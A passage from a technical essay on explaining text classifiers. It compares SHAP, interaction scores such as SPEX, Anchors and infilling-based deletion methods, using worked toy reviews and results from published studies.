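The limitation comes from adding up separate word scores. In any such formula, the outputs for "both key words" and "neither" must add up to the same total as the outputs for "only the first" and "only the second". These totals are 1 and 0 for Review A, and 1 and 2 for Review B, so no choice of word scores can fit either classifier.

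Leave-one-out and LIME do give the two reviews different scores, but they can't distinguish some other rules. Leave-one-out gives every word in Review B a score of zero, as it would if the classifier labeled every text positive. Four scores are too few to record the classifier's outputs for all 16 copies of a four-word text.

A more striking case comes from an experiment by Lundberg and Lee, though they used it to support SHAP. They described a sickness score to 30 people. The score is 5 for a patient with a fever or a cough alone, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. The participants then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms, and their answers agreed much better with SHAP's than with LIME's.

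SHAP gives each of the two symptoms +1 because a symptom adds 5 to the sickness score if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, which averages to 1. This division is fair, and people who knew the rule found it natural. But anyone who used the two positive scores to predict the effect of removing the cough would expect the sickness score to fall, when it actually rises from 2 to 5. An experimenter who deletes a word with a positive score from a review could be misled in the same way.

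### Scores for groups of words

One remedy is to score groups of words as well. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, work with interaction scores, which measure what a group contributes beyond its separate members. For a pair of words a and b, the basic quantity is

v(T with a and b) − v(T with a) − v(T with b) + v(T)

where T is a set of other words. The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all such sets. In Review A, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for "not" and "bad", whatever else is present. In Review B, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for "great" and "excellent".

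| Rule | Shapley value of each key word | Interaction score of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both words needed (Review A) | 1/2 | +1 |
| Either word enough (Review B) | 1/2 | −1 |
| Each word adds 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 |

In these two reviews, deleting one of the two words should leave the label unchanged if the pair's score is −1 and change it if the score is +1. An experimenter needs to know this before interpreting a stated reason that stays the same after the deletion.

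The uniqueness theorem gives a single answer for word scores but not for interaction scores, for which Fumagalli and colleagues count three competing definitions, each with its own axioms. Under the Shapley interaction index, the scores for the single words and the pair add up to 2 for Review A and 0 for Review B, instead of the 1 that local accuracy requires. The Shapley-Taylor index, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes in a survey of such methods, does satisfy local accuracy. It gives each key word 0 and the pair 1 in Review A, and each key word 1 and the pair −1 in Review B. SHAP-IQ is a sampling method that can estimate any of these indices, using every run of the model for all the scores.

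The number of groups soon becomes too large to check them all. A hundred words form 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 inputs. Their method handles around 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one per group, where each term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of the group's words are masked. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover a message from a noisy signal. This lets it find the large terms without checking every group.

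Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, using 160 film reviews. They masked words at random and measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output. The results below are R² values, and a negative value means the explanation predicted worse than always guessing the average output.

| Words in the review | SHAP | LIME | SPEX |
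|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 64–127 | −1.17 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 256–511 | −6.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

SHAP's figures are very poor, but the test isn't quite fair to it. As Kang and colleagues point out, Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the outputs for masked texts. Review A is a small example of how these two aims conflict. Over its 16 copies, SHAP's formula has an R² of 1/3. Subtracting 1/4 from every prediction, with the word scores unchanged, raises the R² to 2/3, but the formula then gives the full review 3/4 instead of 1. The conflict is probably much worse in long reviews, because random masking almost never produces a text that is nearly full or nearly empty. The table is still a good reason not to use SHAP scores to predict the effect of removing many words at once.

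In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails", which is confusing. SPEX shows that the two words work as a pair. Kang and colleagues also gave language models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX grouped both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever" in one negative interaction. These words also appear in the famous version, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have fitted that version too closely.

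That is a plausible reading of one example, but the example doesn't confirm it. The researchers had a better check for a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, which was right only 11.8% of the time. The puzzle's last sentence is a warning that pulling the lever may strain you because you haven't stretched. The sentence should help, since it gives another reason not to pull the lever, but SPEX gave many of its words negative scores. When the researchers removed it, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

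SPEX needed roughly 16,000 to 43,000 model runs per text in these experiments. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this to about a tenth with no loss of fit. They noticed that when a large group of words affects a language model's output, smaller groups within it usually do too. On film reviews and image captions, over 80% of the groups formed by removing one word from an important group were also important. ProxySPEX therefore trains a set of decision trees, which are good at learning such patterns, to predict the language model's output on masked texts, then extracts the important groups from the trees. It does badly when a group matters but the smaller groups within it don't.

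It is harder to show that these groups are the right ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several articles, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that human annotators had marked than other interaction methods did. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked supporting facts without indicating which ones work together. Agreement with the annotators also measures how plausible the groups seem to people. The explanations are long, too. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to match the full fit for a film review or a captioned image, and they concede that interactions are harder to read than a single score for each word.

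## Anchors: finding words that are enough for the prediction

Anchors explains a prediction with one small set of words, rather than scores for words or groups of words. Those words are enough to keep the label, whatever happens to the rest of the text. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed the method two years after LIME, partly because LIME's scores don't indicate which other texts they apply to. In the paper's example, LIME explains why a sentiment classifier labelled one sentence positive and gives "not" a positive score. A reader might expect "not" to have the same effect in a second sentence, where it counts as negative. The anchors for the two sentences are "not" and "bad", which together secure a positive label, and "not" and "good", which together secure a negative one. Each anchor applies only to texts that contain both of its words.

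### Precision and coverage

To test a set of words A from a text x, the method makes many perturbations that keep every word in A and change some of the others. The precision of A is the share of these copies that get the original label:

precision(A) = P(label of z = label of x), for copies z that keep A

A is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95, a threshold users can change. Precision depends only on the predicted label, not on its probability, so if a change to the text lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.93 to 0.55, LIME and SHAP record a large fall but Anchors records no difference.

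The complete text has a precision of 1, because no words are left to change, but it is useless as an explanation. The method therefore looks for anchors with high coverage, which is the probability that a perturbation still contains A when any word may be changed. Adding a word to a set can never raise its coverage, so the method tends to select short anchors.

Sometimes no short anchor exists. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a table of census data, where a classifier assigned a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve attributes. A user learns little from such an anchor except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative here.

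### Two rules for changing the other words

In the 2018 paper, the method swaps words outside the anchor for random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. "Film is not bad" might become "Plot is not bad". Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) proved in *A Sea of Words* that the released code's default procedure is instead equivalent to tossing a coin for each word outside the anchor and replacing the word with UNK if the coin lands heads. A typical result is "UNK is not bad". The release they studied didn't include the paper's rule, but users could have a language model fill the gaps instead of using UNK. Another software package, Alibi, offers all three options, according to its *Anchors* documentation.

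The choice of replacements matters because precision is measured on the altered copies. Under the paper's rule, "Great cast, excellent script" could become "Good cast, superb script", which most sentiment classifiers would still call positive. If at least 95% of the copies keep the original label with no words held fixed, the anchor is empty. An empty anchor may mean that the prediction doesn't need any particular words, which is Alibi's interpretation, or only that the replacements were too similar to the original words to change the label. Replacing words with UNK instead can remove the praise altogether.

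Coin tosses also produce different copies from LIME's. For a text with 30 distinct words, about one LIME copy in 30 lacks just one word. With coin tosses and no words held fixed, only about one copy in 36 million does, and 96% of copies have between 10 and 20 words masked. Anchors counts all copies equally, while LIME weights them. So an anchor mostly describes what happens when about half of the other words are missing. Lopardo and colleagues warn that such copies can be meaningless and fool a classifier.

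### The search

The table gives the precision of some sets of words in the two reviews under the coin-toss rule.

| Words kept in Review A | Precision | Words kept in Review B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | none | 3/4 |
| Film | 1/4 | cast | 3/4 |
| not | 1/2 | Great | 1 |
| bad | 1/2 | excellent | 1 |
| not, bad | 1 | Great, excellent | 1 |

In Review A, "not" and "bad" both remain in a quarter of the copies if neither is held fixed, and in half of the copies if "not" is held fixed. Review B loses its positive label only if both words of praise are deleted, which happens in a quarter of the copies.

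With a real classifier, these values are unknown, and a long text has too many sets of words to test them all. The search therefore starts with an empty set and adds one word at a time. In the first round for Review A, the candidates are "Film", "is", "not" and "bad". To estimate a candidate's precision, the search makes copies of the review that keep the candidate and runs the classifier on them.

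Giving every candidate the same number of runs would waste many of them on words like "Film". Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Ribeiro and colleagues use an existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB. For each candidate, it keeps an estimate of the precision and a range that probably contains the true value. At each step, it takes the candidate with the highest estimate and the rival whose range extends highest, makes one new copy for each, and updates both ranges. It stops when the top of the rival's range is no more than 0.1 above the bottom of the leader's. Without this tolerance, the algorithm could run indefinitely on Review A, where "not" and "bad" are tied.

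The search then checks whether the chosen set reaches the threshold. If the range for its precision includes 0.95, the search makes more copies until the range lies entirely above or below 0.95. At least 95% of an anchor's copies should keep the label, and the search aims for 95% confidence that they do.

Ribeiro and colleagues use beam search, which keeps the ten best sets of words after each round and extends each by one word. They keep several sets because the best single word may not belong to the best pair, and a search that kept only that word could not undo the choice. Once the search has found an anchor, it discards any set whose coverage isn't higher than the anchor's, since adding words to a set cannot raise its coverage. The anchor with the highest coverage is the explanation.

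For Review A, no single word reaches 0.95, so the search goes to a second round and finds "not" and "bad". For Review B, it finds "Great" or "excellent" in the first round. Under the coin-toss rule, a set of k words survives intact in 1 of 2^k copies, so the anchor for Review A has a coverage of 1/4 and the anchor for Review B has 1/2. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) points out that the shortest anchor therefore always has the highest coverage.

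### What an anchor leaves out

Anchors distinguishes the two rules that SHAP could not. It returns two words when the classifier needs both and one word when either is enough. But for Review B it arbitrarily picks one of the two words of praise, so a reader who sees the anchor "Great" cannot tell that "excellent" would also have been enough.

Lopardo and Garreau found the same kind of omission with a classifier that predicts positive if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave each word a positive score, with the highest for "good". Anchors returned only "good", as it also did for a classifier that checks only for "good".

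These omissions follow from the definition of an anchor. If someone deletes "Great" from Review B and the label stays positive, the anchor isn't wrong, because it only covers cases where "Great" stays and other words change. Testing an anchor therefore means changing the words outside it. This makes an anchor a poor guide to which deletions should affect the label or the model's stated reason for it.

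Repetition can make a necessary word disappear from an anchor. Lopardo and Garreau used a classifier that predicts positive only if "very" and "good" are both present. For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor contains both words. The coin-toss rule treats each occurrence of a word separately, so if a review has m occurrences of "very" and only "good" is held fixed, the probability that at least one "very" survives is

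1 − (1/2)^m

With four occurrences of "very", the precision of "good" alone is 0.94, just below the threshold. With five, it is 0.97, and "good" becomes an anchor by itself. In 100 runs of the released code on each review, "very" usually appeared in the anchor when the review had four occurrences, but rarely when it had five. The prediction depends on "very" just as much in both reviews, since deleting every occurrence would change the label. Lopardo and Garreau call this behaviour undesirable. LIME avoids it by deleting all occurrences of a word together. Raising the threshold to 0.99 doesn't solve the problem, since "very" would still drop out at seven occurrences.

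The same arithmetic applies to interchangeable words. If a review contains five words of praise and any one of them is enough for a positive label, at least one remains in 97% of the copies. The empty set then reaches the threshold, even though the classifier responds only to praise.

### Confident predictions have many anchors

Lopardo and colleagues also worked out which words Anchors should choose in less artificial cases, assuming that the search tests every possible set of words. They studied classifiers that use TF-IDF, which counts words but gives more weight to rare ones, and proved that such a search never includes a word the classifier ignores. The released code estimates precision from a limited number of copies and sometimes does include one.

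They next analysed linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, and concluded that Anchors should start with the words that contribute most to the label and add more until the set reaches the threshold. To check this, they ran the released code on three collections of reviews and compared each anchor with an equally long list of the words that contributed most. They measured overlap from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical).

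| Reviews | All positive predictions | Predictions with probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The match is good for doubtful predictions but poor overall on Yelp and IMDB. When a classifier is very confident, many different sets of words keep the label in 95% of copies, and the code picks one of them more or less at random. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a shorter account of this work by the same researchers, notes that the official code isn't designed to output the best anchor. The researchers also found a similar pattern in neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, where high confidence was even more common. Capable language models are often almost certain of their labels too. When a model is this confident, a word's absence from the anchor is very weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

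### Users with tables and pictures

An anchor can still be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues asked a model which animal was featured in a photograph, and it correctly answered "dog". The anchor was the single word "What". The model gave the same answer when they asked what floor was featured.

They also tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do, recruiting 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The models predicted people's income, predicted whether former prisoners would be re-arrested, and answered questions about two pictures. None of these tasks was text classification, although the explanations for the pictures highlighted words in the questions. The students predicted the models' outputs on new cases, first without explanations and then after seeing one from LIME or Anchors. The researchers asked them to make a prediction only if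 they were very confident, and they could otherwise answer "I don't know".

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the students' predictions that were correct, and the figure in brackets is the share of cases in which they made a prediction.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100.0% (43.1%) |
| Re-arrest | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
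| First picture | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Second picture | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

Students who saw an anchor were rarely wrong, mostly because they knew when to say "I don't know". They were also faster, averaging 13 seconds per income prediction versus 28.5 with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

But anchors didn't do better on every measure. On the re-arrest task, students who saw one LIME explanation made equally accurate predictions in more than twice as many cases as students who saw one anchor. After two explanations on the income task, students were right 89.9% of the time with LIME and 87.4% with anchors. On the re-arrest task, they were right 72.9% of the time with LIME and 95.8% with anchors. How to interpret these results depends on how serious a mistake is. On the income task with one explanation, students using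 LIME got about 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong, while those using anchors got 43% right and none wrong.

### SHAP, LIME and Anchors on detectors of machine-written text

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) compares LIME, SHAP and Anchors on three detectors that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. All three detectors use language models, and their accuracies were 99%, 92% and 74%. The documents were 305 answers to questions, each 50 to 150 words long, written by people or by ChatGPT.

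With default settings, Anchors often failed to finish a single document within an hour. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.75, capped the number of copies at 200 per candidate and had a language model replace at most 20% of the tokens in each copy. An explanation then took around 5 minutes for the two more accurate detectors, compared with about 30 seconds for LIME. The results therefore apply to a weakened version of Anchors. At a threshold of 0.75, Review B would need no anchor words under the coin-toss rule.

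One of their tests, called the pointing game, uses documents that mix human and machine sentences. If the detector labels such a document "machine", the word the explanation ranks as most important should come from a machine sentence. Anchors doesn't rank words, so its score is the share of anchor words that come from sentences matching the detector's label. The researchers also measured how well repeated explanations of the same document agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate study, 36 people with a background in computer science predicted the detectors' decisions before and after seeing explanations.

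| Measure | SHAP | LIME | Anchors | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Agreement between repeated runs | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.17 |
| Users' accuracy before explanations | 75.5% | 74.1% | 69.4% | – |
| Users' accuracy after explanations | 77.8% | 64.4% | 69.9% | – |

SHAP did best on all of these measures. Its agreement was high partly because the version they used involves no randomness, so it gives identical explanations whenever the detector is deterministic. Anchors beat random scores in the pointing game by a small but statistically significant margin. That advantage may not be reliable, because Schoenegger (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, a master's thesis on the same detectors, reported that neither LIME nor Anchors beat the random baseline for faithfulness.

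In another test, the researchers masked the words that each method considered most important, up to ten per document. On documents that the detectors had labelled correctly, accuracy fell by 50% with SHAP's words, 47% with LIME's and 28% with Anchors'. Masking ten random words lowered it by 51%, so none of the methods did better than chance at ten words, perhaps because masking any ten words is enough to confuse these detectors. The low figure for Anchors is to be expected, because an anchor can be a single word and a document may contain several sets of words that are each enough for the label.

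Explanations didn't help users much. The small gains with SHAP and Anchors could easily be due to chance, while the drop with LIME was statistically significant. Yet users rated LIME the most useful of the three and Anchors the least, whereas most of the students in the 2018 study preferred anchors to LIME. Several differences between the studies might explain this. The Vienna participants had to choose "machine" or "human" every time, so they couldn't benefit from knowing when an anchor didn't apply. Their anchors also had a lower threshold, and few people have an intuition for which words suggest that a machine wrote a text.

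### Outputs more complex than a label

Ribeiro and colleagues also applied Anchors to a program that translates English into Portuguese. Its output is a sentence rather than the single label or short answer of the earlier examples, so they chose one feature of the translation to explain. Portuguese has several words for "this", depending on the gender of the noun. For the sentence "This is the question we must address", they asked which English words ensured that the translation contained "Esta", the feminine form. The anchor was "This", "is" and "question", which makes sense because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine.

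A similar experiment could find the words that ensure a model's stated reason mentions, say, the acting in a film. Someone would first have to choose which feature of the reason to explain, and the anchor would explain only that feature. Ribeiro and colleagues left explaining a complex output as a whole to future work and called it an open problem for explanation methods in general.

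## What happens when deletion leaves broken text

Deleting "bad" from Review A leaves "Film is not", which hardly anyone would write. A real classifier still assigns this fragment a probability, even if its training data contained nothing similar. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution text. If the probability of a positive label falls, the loss of "bad" may explain only part of the fall, because the unfinished sentence may also affect the result.

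### Input reduction

A model can also keep the same prediction on damaged text when the prediction ought to change. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted the word scored least important from a text, scored the remaining words again, and repeated this for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They called this input reduction. If word scores measure importance, the words left at the end should be the ones that matter.

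The text left after deletion was often gibberish. One model answered questions about a passage in which Nikola Tesla spends John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. Deletion cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, about two words of each question remained. Crowd workers who saw the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for workers who saw the full ones.

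Another passage names the places where the Panthers and the Broncos practised, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. "Broncos" was the first word deleted. Without it nobody can tell which team the question is about, yet the model kept its answer and its confidence stayed at about 0.9. Leave-one-out would give "Broncos" a very low score. Feng and colleagues point out that the flaw is in the model, not the explanation, since the score correctly shows that the model's answer didn't depend on the team's name.

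They attribute this to overconfidence. Training rewards confident answers to sensible questions but never rewards uncertainty about nonsense. When they trained the model further to be as uncertain as possible about reduced questions, the average length of a reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. These were small, specialised networks, so the numbers may not apply to current language models. But ChatGPT's 0.80 confidence that "One of the, movies" was a positive review looks like the same problem.

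### Whether the output for a fragment explains anything

The best-known form of the out-of-distribution objection comes from Sara Hooker and colleagues, who argue that when the output changes, nobody can tell whether lost information or strange text caused the change. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. They argue that for a particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the change. Training on such fragments would have produced a different model, which might have responded differently.

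Their own argument is that people who see word scores expect them to reflect what the model learned from its training data. Suppose someone trains BERT, an early language model, to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by replacing the word with the placeholder MASK. Every score depends on the output for MASK, which never occurred in the training data for this task. That output depends largely on chance, such as the random numbers that training started from. If one classifier gives MASK a 0.5 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.9, a word that both rate at 0.98 gets a score of 0.48 with the first and 0.08 with the second.

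I think this is the right way to put the objection, as long as it isn't taken too far. A deletion result always shows how the program treats a particular string of words, but it may not show much about how the program processed the original text.

Hase and colleagues propose including fragments in the training data. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps the label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Because the method changes how the model is trained, it can't help explain a closed model or one that is already in use. The 2018 remedy, by contrast, trained models to be unsure about shortened texts instead of keeping the label. The two groups shortened their texts in different ways, but the contrast suggests that there is no agreed right answer for an input like "Film is not".

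### One missing word or half the text

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much deleting words lowers the accuracy of BERT-based classifiers on three datasets. SST consists of sentences from film reviews, each about 20 tokens long. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a pair has about 24 tokens. In MultiRC, the task is to decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, and an example has about 299 tokens. The figures below are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

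| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Deleting a single token lowered the classifiers' performance only slightly. LIME's copies, which lack half their tokens on average, lowered it far more. Some of that larger drop must come from lost evidence, since a person who reads only half of a review will also misjudge it more often. Broken grammar alone therefore accounts for at most 16.38 points of the drop on SST, and possibly much less. Because most tokens matter little, the small average drop for single tokens could also hide a few deletions that lower performance badly.

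The natural remedy is infilling, which replaces the removed word with one that fits the sentence. The version that Pham and colleagues tested, called input marginalization, came from Kim and colleagues in 2020. It hides a word w, has BERT suggest replacements v with their probabilities p(v), and runs the classifier on each resulting sentence. It then compares f(x) with the average

Σ p(v) · f(x with v in place of w)

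using log-odds instead of plain probabilities. For a single word, this is close to the expected output that Lundberg and Lee had in mind when they defined SHAP.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence that averaging over BERT's replacements improves on plain leave-one-out. This is because BERT's most likely word is often the original, and putting it back changes nothing. Suppose BERT fills "Film is not ___" with "bad" 60% of the time and otherwise picks words that make Review A's classifier output 0. The average output is 0.6, so "bad" scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on the probability scale, although the label depends on it completely.

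One of the researchers' examples contains the phrase "hot air balloons". BERT predicts each of these words with near certainty from the other two, so each one scores close to zero. The researchers replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers three times, and the scores stayed close to zero each time. Because these scores don't depend on the classifier, they can't explain it. Such cases aren't rare, since BERT's top prediction was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC.

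Kim and colleagues had reported better results for input marginalization. Pham and colleagues traced the difference to Kim's measure, which had BERT replace the top-scoring words instead of deleting them. On both SST and e-SNLI, input marginalization, which also replaces words, scored better when the measure replaced them, and leave-one-out, which deletes words, scored better when the measure deleted them. The same bias should make ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour methods that delete words.

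To get around this, the researchers also removed the top-scoring words from the training texts and trained new classifiers on what remained. A larger drop in accuracy means the explanation method was better at finding informative words. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for leave-one-out, 76.2% for input marginalization and 89.2% for random words. In other settings, leave-one-out and input marginalization did not differ significantly. Leave-one-out also agreed better overall with the words people had highlighted on all three datasets.

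Infilling did help when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill every gap in LIME's copies with the most likely word, then ran the retraining test, where lower accuracy is again better.

| Top words deleted before retraining | LIME | LIME with BERT infilling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

The gain remained when the top words were replaced instead of deleted, though at 30% it almost vanished. Agreement with human highlights got slightly worse. The retraining test also examines new classifiers, so it shows which words carry information about the label, not which words the original classifier used. The results are therefore decent evidence that infilling improves LIME's choice of words, but indirect evidence that it makes LIME more faithful.

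### Infilling by a large language model

*LIME-LLM*, from January 2026, goes further and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the copies. Claude writes one text for each of LIME's rows, and must keep the words marked 1 unchanged and replace those marked 0. For half of the copies, it must choose replacements that preserve the classifier's label. For the other half, it must push the text towards a different label and must not use synonyms of important words, so that "terrible" doesn't just become "poor". The rows for this second half mostly mask words that already seem influential, such as strong sentiment words. As in LIME, a linear model then produces the scores, but it uses only 20 copies instead of 5,000.

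The evaluation used 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets. It compared the scores with human-marked words using ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Random scores would give about 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech (HateXplain) | Grammar (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
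| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Relative to LIME, these are gains of 34%, 87% and 135%. The two larger gains are hard to trust because LIME did much worse than chance on those datasets. Reversing its ranking would give 0.664 on hate speech and 0.745 on grammar, both better than LIME-LLM. The paper attributes the grammar result to broken copies carrying no signal, but that should produce a score near 0.5. The cause seems more systematic, perhaps in how the signs of LIME's scores were read in the comparison. The 34% gain on film reviews is more believable, since LIME was close to chance there.

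Even that gain is in plausibility, because the test rewards scores that match people's choices. The test may also favour Claude. According to the main text, two people independently marked the important words in the film reviews and grammar examples, but according to an appendix, they verified words that an earlier Claude model had highlighted. If the appendix is right, the method and the answer key are partly based on the same assumptions.

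Telling the infilling model which label to aim for creates another problem. Suppose Claude has to make "Great cast, excellent script" negative and the only masked word is "cast". It might write "Great disappointment, excellent script". The added word "disappointment" may well lower a sentiment classifier's output, and the linear model will then attribute some of that fall to the removal of "cast", even though "cast" had contributed nothing.

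The score also depends on the infilling model, even when the classifier stays the same. Replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 0.681 to 0.578 on film reviews and from 0.627 to 0.550 on hate speech. Replacing Claude with Gemini 3 Flash raised the hate speech score to 0.659.

### Comparing an explanation with random words

Another approach accepts that every way of removing words does some damage, and compares explanations with random choices that suffer the same damage. In 2021, Hase and colleagues had already found that most explanation methods, including LIME and Anchors, couldn't consistently beat a random search given the same computing budget. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turned the comparison with chance into a statistical test. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

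retention = [f(kept tokens) − f(empty text)] / [f(x) − f(empty text)]

In one example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 for an empty text. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the full text's 0.28 gain over the empty text, a retention of 0.79. The explanation is then compared with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens, scored the same way. If it beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would get about 50%.

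The test removed tokens in two ways, by deletion and by retrieval infill, which replaces them with stretches of text from other examples in the dataset after filtering out words that reveal a label. The explanations came from seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and used either attention (how heavily the model weights each token) or gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's internal representation).

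Switching from deletion to infill could reverse the result. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with infill. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.5%. On long film reviews, infill usually raised the win rate, and for Llama 3.2 it rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it so badly that infill is a fairer test of the explanation.

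The 44-point gap is an extreme case. The median gap across the 21 attention results on shorter texts was 1.7 points. But the random baseline was useful under deletion alone, because it showed that the explanation did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method. Some gradient explanations picked "a" and ignored adjectives like "gorgeous".

It's unclear which figure to believe for Llama 3.2, because deletion may have overstated the explanation's faithfulness and infill may have understated it. Retrieved text isn't neutral. In the "gorgeous" example, the replacements include "slow" and "familiar", which sound like mild criticism. The problem may be worse on e-SNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, and fragments of unrelated sentences can change that relation. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that infill can also preserve some of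 the evidence and so understate faithfulness. They advise reporting both results and trusting an explanation more when the two agree, which seems sensible.

Placeholders gave the worst results. In a small test on GPT-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion but only 12.9% when UNK replaced the removed tokens. Models that write from left to right apparently handle strings of placeholders very badly, so it is worth checking what an explanation package inserts before trusting its scores for such a model.

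### One token and a reversed answer

Current models can still be very sensitive to a single deletion. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on yes-or-no questions from CLADDER, a program that generates puzzles about cause and effect from templates. They ran each question 100 times as written, then 100 times for each token they removed. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly all 100 times as written, but its accuracy fell to about 0% when they removed "hard" from "hard-working".

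The damaged text probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because GPT-5.2 also did badly on an intact question in the same test. That question was nearly the same but had different variable names. GPT-5.2 got it right only 8% of the time, and removing any of several tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. So changing a few names in an intact question could lower accuracy as much as deleting "hard" did.

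Clarke and colleagues think the models have learned superficial patterns from published CLADDER questions. As evidence, they removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, which the questions need to have a determinate answer. Accuracy across five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. These questions are puzzles rather than ordinary texts to classify, and the collapse after "hard" is among the most dramatic results, so it is weak evidence of how often one deletion would reverse the label of a film review.

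A leave-one-out score for "hard" would be close to 1 and would correctly record what the model did. It would be misleading only if someone concluded that GPT-5.2 had reasoned about hard work. Infilling could easily miss the effect, because "hard" is such an obvious word before "-working" that a language model would probably restore it.

### Where infilling helps

Infilling is most justified when a method removes many words at once, as LIME and Anchors do, and as SHAP does for its nearly empty copies. It also makes sense for tasks like judging grammar, where deleting a word can create the fault the classifier is meant to detect. Anyone using it should read a sample of the filled-in texts to check whether infilling has restored the deleted evidence or added new evidence.

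Deleting a single word leaves much less to repair, and infilling can make the explanation worse by restoring predictable words, which hides their effect. Infilling doesn't help with redundant evidence either. Given "___ cast, excellent script", a language model will probably supply another word of praise, so Review B stays positive and "great" still scores about zero. To remove the praise, an experimenter has to ask for an edit that deliberately changes the text's meaning.

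Many single deletions leave good English, such as the one that turns Review A into "Film is bad". If the model's stated reason stays the same after such a deletion, broken text can't be the explanation.

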